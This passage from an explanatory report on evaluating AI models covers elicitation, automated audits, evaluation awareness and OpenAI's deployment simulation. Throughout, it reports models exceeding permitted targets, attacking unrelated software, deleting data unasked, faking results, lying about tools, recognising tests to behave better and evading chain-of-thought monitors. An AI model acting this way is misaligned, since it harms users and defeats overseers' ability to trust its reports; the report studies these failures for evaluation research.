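Giving a model more tokens is only one way to elicit its abilities. In an early experiment, METR (2024) measured how much GPT-4 improved through OpenAI's post-training and then through METR's own work. METR used 195 fairly easy tasks in programming, cybersecurity, research and reasoning, and allowed 500,000 tokens per task. The base model succeeded at 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded at 30% with the same simple scaffold. METR reports the difference as 26 percentage points, presumably because it rounded the two scores.

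METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, an increase too small to rule out chance. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. METR still expected considerable room for improvement, partly because it had limited means of training the model further.

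Later accounts don't always match these results. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) write in *Frontier Lag* that METR found elicitation made much more difference than the model version did. In the original study, OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and METR's own elicitation made much less. This matters to outside testers because they usually receive a model after post-training and can add only their own elicitation.

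The study is also a poor guide to how current models use compute. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while AISI found that models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that, even in GPT-4's day, some improvements made after training were worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, at less than 1% of the cost.

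More recent experiments give conflicting results on how much the scaffold matters. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. The basic scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, while the other two made it plan first. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points.

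That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault. With those attempts counted as failures, the difference was 14 points, and for GPT-5.5 it was only 6. The basic scaffold also had different tools, so planning may not explain the whole effect. The results did not support Starace's expectation that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models.

METR (2026) found much smaller effects. Running GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, instead of METR's usual scaffolds, did not make a large difference to either model's time horizon. This may be because METR's scaffolds were already good, and replacing a good scaffold may help much less than replacing a poor one. According to Starace, METR had spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study. In 2024, METR also found that two ready-made agents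 did noticeably worse than its own simple one.

### The gap in published research

Many published evaluations use weaker models than the best available and don't report how hard the researchers tried to elicit the models' abilities. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, programming, education and science. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the best model in the typical paper was 10.45 points behind the strongest one available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

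The true gap may be smaller, because most papers don't say when they ran their tests and the researchers had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the typical gap was 3.52 points. The gap measures how old or weak the tested models were, but not whether a newer model would have changed a paper's conclusion.

Papers also often leave out details about their tests. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a low score is due to the model or its settings.

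Developers and benchmark creators leave out similar details. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources on their seven benchmarks, including system cards, launch announcements and leaderboards, and found that 42 did not state a token budget. METR (2026) notes that a single score is adequate if extra spending barely changes it, but that a good measure must account for spending if the score keeps rising. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is developing ways to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

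## Searching for misbehaviour with people and automated auditors

Researchers began the experiments on token budgets and scaffolds with a list of tasks and a way of marking the answers. Testers also have to look for problems that nobody has listed yet, such as a model faking a result or deleting a file its user needs, and how much they find depends on where they look.

Two tests of whether models stay within their limits ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite order. OpenAI tested whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. AISI looked for similar behaviour in simulated cybersecurity work, where the model could attack outside software projects unrelated to its task. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra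 completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol. The behaviour became much rarer when AISI told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope.

Repeating either test would not have revealed the other result. Suppose a model fakes its results in 10% of long tasks that are impossible, and never does so elsewhere. Ten thousand short conversations would not reveal the faking, but 50 long, impossible tasks would have a 99.5% chance of revealing it at least once.

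### What human testers find

Expert red teamers can change their approach after every answer. A biologist may notice that a well-written plan depends on a step that never works in practice.

Anthropic's biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests how much expert time such work can take. The exercise wasn't red teaming, but it drew on the same kind of expertise to measure how much the model helps people with difficult scientific work. According to passages of the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 16 people worked on a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on one about rare earths. If each used the full 16 hours, the exercise took 512 hours, excluding time spent grading the reports, which is more than 20 times the 22 hours that SecureBio's specialists spent talking to GPT-5.5.

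Of the 32 participants, 27 thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But there were also problems that a multiple-choice test would have missed. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Some teams had trouble with the product and its tools, which may have had nothing to do with the model's ability.

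Experts don't always agree. In biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, the evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two leading experts judged the model weak at coming up with threats. They may have tested different skills, but with so few people involved, it is hard to separate differences in the tests from differences of opinion.

Experts are also useful when a fixed test becomes too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new set from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which a count of solved tasks alone would not have shown. OpenAI also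 had experts lead assessments against a hardened browser and operating system.

### How an automated audit works

An automated auditor carries out a similar search with an AI model in place of the human tester. One widely used tool is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, describe how it works. An audit has five steps:

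1. A person writes a seed instruction that tells the auditor what to investigate, such as whether the model will hide a mistake from its user. This takes thought, but testers can reuse the instruction on every later model. The main weakness is that nobody writes an instruction for a danger nobody has thought of.
2. The auditor invents a situation to fit the instruction. It plays the user and makes up the output of any software tools, so if the tested model opens a file, the auditor writes what the file contains. This takes computing, and the auditor may add implausible details or drift away from the instruction.
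3. The tested model replies, and the exchange continues for up to a set number of turns. Petri normally lets the auditor go back and try another approach. Each turn takes more computing, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test.
4. Another AI model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as how concerning the behaviour was. The judge may misread the transcript, refuse to score it or lack access to the tested model's reasoning.
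5. People read some of the transcripts. This takes the most staff time, and if they read only those with high scores, they will miss any failure that the judge overlooked.

More careful judging also takes more computation. Ahlqvist and colleagues had people label 65 transcripts and compared the labels with the scores of several judges. Scores from a judge that rated one quality at a time matched the human labels better than scores from one that rated all the qualities together, but the first judge had to process the transcript again for each quality.

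Human review is often the bottleneck in an audit, as a rough calculation shows. *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the model's audit at 2,300 sessions scored on about 30 measures. If each session had 30 turns of 1,000 tokens, and both models reread the conversation at every turn, each model would read about 465,000 tokens per session. At $4 per million tokens, the reading for the whole audit would cost about $8,600. A person who spent 15 minutes on each transcript would need 575 hours, or more than 14 working weeks.

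### When a model recognises the test

This effort may be misdirected if the model behaves differently in tests. Evaluation awareness became a prominent concern with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model called out its testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time. Anthropic found that it generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test. OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of testing has already influenced alignment test results.

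Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. One set of tests used many variants of three scenarios in which earlier models had opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 often said that it was being tested. Anthropic explains in the card, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that it expected the model to recognise the other variants without saying so. It therefore did not trust the results to reflect real situations and chose not to report them in full.

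A simple formula shows why running more variants would not have helped. If a model recognises a share a of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

If a model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest, the measured misbehaviour rate will be 0.5%. With 10,000 runs, the margin of error is only about 0.14 percentage points, but the rate in real use, where there is no test to recognise, could be ten times the estimate.

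Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test would only partly solve the problem. If the model mentions half of the tests it recognises, 5,500 of the 10,000 runs would remain, including 4,500 in which it recognised the test without saying so. The 50 cases of misbehaviour would then give a rate of 0.9%, still far below 5%.

Researchers can instead try to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. They look for internal activity associated with that recognition, weaken it and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of the improvement. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as finding that the same approach with Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly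 cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other tests.

These experiments are informative but hard to interpret. One of the patterns that had grown stronger during Sonnet 4.5's training represented "fake or suspicious content". Weakening a pattern like that might also make a model less wary of a genuinely harmful request, so some of the extra misbehaviour might be unrelated to whether the model thinks it is being tested.

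### Awareness in the latest models

Recent models show more signs of awareness that they are being tested. The GPT-6.2 card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its chain of thought. A judge that relies on the model's written reasoning may therefore miss part of what is happening. Mowshowitz suspects that this awareness led Astra to underperform on the biology tests, though differences between those tests could also explain the experts' conflicting results.

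Anthropic had already reported significant rates of awareness in Mythos 5, and the rate rose again with Mythos 5.2. In the Mythos 5.2 audit, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these shares of transcripts from the card:

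| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which counted only what the model expressed openly. They also don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Without one, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the audit's other results. A model that recognised every test but behaved the same in real use would be less worrying than one that recognised few tests but changed its behaviour whenever it did.

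Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks the models' suspicion makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into the models' internal workings.

### Making audits more realistic

Testers can also try to make the test harder to recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in September 2026. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, limited each audit to 30 turns, and did not let the auditor go back to an earlier turn.

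The first method, critique refinement, uses more inference compute on each of the auditor's turns. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool output. A separate copy of the tested model criticises each draft for realism, and the auditor revises it. After two rounds, the auditor has written 12 versions. The copy compares them in pairs, and the audit continues with the version the copy judges most like real use.

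The other method, called DISH, runs the tested model inside a real programming tool, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so that the instructions and tool descriptions match those in actual use. The auditor still makes up what happens inside the tool.

To measure realism, the team asked another copy of the tested model which was more realistic, an audit transcript or a real one. The realism win rate is how often it chose the audit. If it couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%. The table gives the results for 149 general seed instructions and for 24 on programming, 12 of which reword the other 12.

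| Tested model | General audits | With critique refinement | Programming audits | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, but every model could still usually pick out the audit. The gains from DISH were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining DISH with a form of critique refinement gave the best result for every model on the programming audits, including 9% for GPT-5.5. Critique refinement made the models mention tests less often, but DISH alone did not.

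Part of the remaining gap might come from the subject matter, since real users rarely give a programming assistant an opportunity for sabotage. To check this, the team started audits with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. With either method alone, the realism win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the models must have detected something other than the task.

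### Longer audits or more realistic ones

Testers could instead use the same computing for longer audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared critique refinement with audits of 235 turns in which the auditor could go back and try different approaches. The two methods used similar amounts of computing, although which used less depended on how the team counted the rereading of stored text.

The long audits found more concerning behaviour. The worst result from each scored higher for concern than the result from critique refinement on all three models compared. But the long audits were less realistic. Even when the team selected the most realistic branch for Sonnet 4.6, its win rate was 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement. Long audits are probably the better choice for now if a tester wants examples of bad behaviour, because current models rarely seem to game these tests. Realism matters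 more if the tester wants to know whether good behaviour will continue in real use.

Realism also changed which failures appeared. GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, but did so less often in more realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, sometimes after identifying the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 was more likely to report actions it had not performed. More realistic audits can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of misbehaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents in which greater realism and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage to near zero.

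The extra realism took more computing, and the auditor also followed its seed instructions less closely. This was especially true with GPT-5.5, where the score for following them fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The realism gains persisted in audits that stayed close to their instructions, so departures from the instructions don't fully explain them.

The study's evidence also has limits. AI judges produced all of its measures, and the team checked only the measure of stated awareness against human labels. A model might also miss signs of a test that its successor would detect. Anthropic supplied most of the computing and employs one of the study's senior researchers, although the team released its prompts and data for others to check.

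### The risk of shared blind spots

Automated auditors are most useful when testers need breadth, speed and repeatability. A few people can use them to run thousands of scenarios, then reuse the same seed instructions on the next model. Human testers would struggle to cover as many situations before a release. Anthropic reported from its audit that Opus 5.5 was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse.

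The auditor, the judge and the tested model may all have learned from similar data, sometimes at the same company. If they share an error about which behaviour is acceptable, the auditor may not test for the problem and the judge may not report it. Running more audits would then add reassuring scores without exposing the problem. Critique refinement adds another risk because a copy of the tested model helps shape the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of collusion but did not investigate it.

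Their experiments show that the choice of model affects the audit. When GPT-5.5 criticised the auditor's drafts, only about 9% of its comments took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 as the critic made the audits follow their instructions again. Testers can rely less on one model by using several, and the team calculated most of its scores by averaging ratings from Anthropic and OpenAI judge models. Models from different companies may still miss some of the same problems, so people need to read a random sample of transcripts as well as those the judges flag.

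Developers can also exchange tests. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. Each company's models were therefore tested in scenarios their own developer had not designed, but both companies tested only models already public.

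## Predicting behaviour by replaying real conversations

An automated auditor invents its situations, and the tested model can usually tell them from real ones. OpenAI has instead tried deployment simulation, in which testers replay past user conversations with a new model and count how often it misbehaves. The developer can use this count to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and later check the forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it on four OpenAI releases.

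### The five steps

1. Testers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
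4. Testers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for the AI model that grades each one. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour becomes the forecast, which the developer can consider when deciding on release.
5. After release, testers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

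Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to summarise a report and then asked which page a figure came from. The simulation keeps both of the user's messages and GPT-5.2's summary, but GPT-5.4 answers the second message. If GPT-5.4 knowingly makes up a page number, a grader counts it as an invented fact.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the method can't show how users would respond. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

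Once a developer has built the system, most of the extra effort is computing. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because testers can cover more situations without writing more tests. But the amount of grading grows quickly, since 200,000 replies need four million judgements if each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour has its own grader.

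### What the study covered

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others involve dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

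The sample included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI's staff and business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise. It also excluded requests through the API and from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where models often work as agents and can do more damage. The main results therefore apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

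For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. The team made its forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI already tests its models on difficult prompts, which are real requests that drew bad answers from earlier models. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with these prompts on disallowed content across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7.

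Part of that gap comes from extremism, which accounted for three of the six misses for the difficult prompts. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. When smaller changes are included, the totals are 20 of 27 for the simulation and 16 of 27 for the difficult prompts. Only 4 of the 13 large changes came from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4.

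These results still favour the simulation. A test built from past failures can become too easy, as the extremism prompts had, while a random sample of conversations keeps producing some bad answers.

### A simple forecast that was hard to beat

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

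The score measures how unlikely the observed number of cases was under each forecast. In the next table, p is the chance of an average result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if neither forecast were better. The results changed as the team revised its forecasts and corrected errors.

| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Simulation beat the no-change forecast | Simulation beat the difficult prompts |
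|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Williams and colleagues found two errors in the inputs for the comparisons. One was in the calculation for the difficult prompts, and the other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting them made the simulation look worse on both comparisons. Because they had already seen the outcomes when they made the corrections, they caution against treating the simulation's final win over the difficult prompts as confirmation.

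The next table gives some of the rates behind these results, all per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 column is also the no-change forecast.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
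| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, which the no-change forecast could not do. But it also predicted a large fall in invented facts, and the rate rose. A few categories largely determine the average. The simulation would have beaten the no-change forecast if invented facts were left out, and would have been much further behind it if lying about tools were left out.

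Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where accuracy mattered more. Its forecast was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, because it was wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every one of those 11 categories by definition. A developer also can't tell before release which categories will change that much.

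The team's other headline figure, a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, should also be read with care, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. Any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate well. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

Press coverage can make the results look better than they are. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 12 of 13 result (as 92%) but leaves out the failure to beat the no-change forecast.

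OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would typically mean a true rate of around 7 to 15. That is accurate enough to detect a fivefold increase, but not to rely on a predicted change of 20%.

### Where the errors come from

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

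Chance can't explain an error of this size. If the simulation replayed about 200,000 conversations, it found about three cases, while the real rate would have produced about 70. Replaying more conversations would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

There are two other possible causes. The simulated setting may differ from the real product, or users may ask the new model for different things. To separate them, the team needed a third measurement, which it could make only after release. It replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

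forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ own replay) × (own replay ÷ actual rate)

"Own replay" is the rate in the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations. The first ratio shows the effect of changing the conversations, because it compares the same model in the same simulated setting on old and new ones. The second isolates the effect of the setting, because it compares the same model on the same kind of conversations in the simulated and real settings.

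For example, suppose a forecast is 25 cases per 100,000, a replay of the new model's own conversations gives 20, and the actual rate is 40. The change in conversations raised the forecast by a factor of 1.25 and the simulated setting halved it, so the forecast is 0.625 times the actual rate. The two errors partly cancel, so a forecast can look more accurate than the simulation behind it.

For GPT-5.4, the setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setting, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with a different system from the one ChatGPT uses, and they have since fixed this. This is encouraging for OpenAI because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask next.

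Changes in how people use a model still matter. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Users may not have caused all of this variation, because OpenAI also changed the model's standing instructions during those weeks. The team had sampled conversations from long periods and now thinks that using only the most recent ones might work better.

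In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI avoids some of the problem by comparing simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Any bias that affects both equally cancels out. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. But the company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use, because it had changed the simulation too much since then. The fifth step is therefore missing for that release, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts are improving.

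### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking was also the method's one success at finding a new kind of misbehaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective test showed that the automated audit would have found it before release. It was the only significant new kind that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. Finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the audit would find others.

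The lowest detectable rate depends on whether the task is to measure a known behaviour or find a new one. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure any behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding a behaviour that nobody has described takes more cases. When OpenAI audited 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, it claimed it could rule out new kinds of behaviour only above a rate of about 0.003%, or one in 35,000 conversations. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases. The claim assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

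OpenAI's work on coding agents suggests that this assumption may be optimistic. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the description of each known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, then checked whether the monitor still recognised serious cases. It rated 95% of them at severity level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so a new kind of serious misbehaviour could be flagged without anyone reading it. OpenAI was developing further checks to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

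### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations contain few of the clues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by asking another copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test, and by searching the model's chain of thought for signs of awareness.

| GPT-5.2 | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
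| Reasoned about being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoned about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

These results are much better than those of the realistic audits in the previous section, although the two studies used different measures and models. The conventional tests often had obvious signs that they were tests, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations classified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

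Later models recognise tests more often, and Mowshowitz expects future versions of Astra to be aware of evaluation all the time unless OpenAI changes course. A forecast based on replayed conversations could still be accurate if the model suspected a test in every conversation, real or replayed, because it would behave the same way in both. The forecast is more likely to be wrong if the model can tell replayed conversations from real ones.

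A more serious weakness is that many graders rely on the chain of thought. They can identify an invented fact, for instance, because the model's reasoning shows that it knew the claim was false. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If a model stopped including this information, the forecast would fall even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. The check after release would miss this error because it uses the same graders.

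### Simulating tools

Agents are harder to replay than conversations. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result can depend on earlier actions and on files or websites that have since changed. Testers can't connect an unreleased model to the live systems, because it might delete data or leak secrets.

OpenAI's solution is to have another AI model make up the tool results. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. To make the results realistic, they gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these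 resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result shows GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the difference, but a stronger model might. When OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for its own release, Sol chose the simulated session 42% of the time. The original session is also less helpful when the new model takes a very different approach, which is when testers most need to know what it will do.

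OpenAI has used simulated tools to assess several models before release. The simulations suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. The company saw a rise of similar size when it monitored real internal use. This supports the forecast, although some of the replayed sessions came from internal use of an earlier version of Sol, so the two results aren't fully independent.

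For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious flags as for Sol. Part of that drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. Internal coding is also a poor guide to what customers' agents will do.

### A version for outsiders

Outside testers can't see private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions from the public data correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

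That is a good result for conversations that users had with much older models in 2023 and 2024. About two-thirds of the replayed conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could tell common failures from rare ones with forecasts like these, but could not detect a modest change. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, because WildChat contains little agentic work.

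Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Public conversations also let outsiders compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditor, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This may be because the replayed prompts reveal a general tendency that extends to more serious situations, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failures. In the second case, the agreement would provide little evidence about serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. GPT-5.4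 may also have favoured other OpenAI models when judging the replies.

### Which effort helps

More conversations help most with rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs once per 100,000 replies, a sample of 200,000 would contain about two cases, and narrowing the margin of error to 25% of the rate would take about six million conversations. Improving the simulated settings and tools helps with errors like the one for calculator hacking.

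A simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay more of the riskiest conversations and then correct the estimate for oversampling them. This works only if past conversations contain something that triggers the failure.

Replayed conversations may not reflect how people will use a new model, because people find new uses for a more capable one. Conversations with a model that can work for ten minutes don't include the jobs users will give to one that can work all night. OpenAI therefore continues to use red teaming and targeted tests alongside its simulations.

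## How a new version is judged against the last one

A deployment simulation puts a new model through the same conversations as the old one. Testers can do the same with any set of tasks, and they learn more that way than by testing each version separately. Suppose two versions attempt the same 500 tasks and get the same result on 450. The new version solves 30 that the old one failed and fails 20 that the old one solved, so its score is two percentage points higher.

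To find the margin of error, count each task as +1 if only the new version solved it, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 if both had the same result. With b wins and c losses on n tasks, the average is (b − c)/n. Its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

The standard error here is 1.4 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to +4.8 points, which means the new version could be slightly worse. With 2,000 tasks and the same proportions (120 wins and 80 losses), the interval runs from about +0.6 to +3.4 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain.

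Pairing helps because neither version can get an easier set of tasks. If the versions had scored 80% and 82% on two separate sets of 500 tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be ±4.9 points instead of ±2.8.

A small net gain can hide a lot of change. A version with 110 wins and 100 losses also gains two points, but it fails 100 tasks that the previous version solved. Some of those losses may be luck. If a model solves 100 of the tasks half the time, comparing two of its runs would show about 25 wins and 25 losses. To find the real regressions, testers can rerun the lost tasks on both versions. They should count only the new attempts, because they chose those tasks based on the first ones.

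### Better, no worse, or below a threshold

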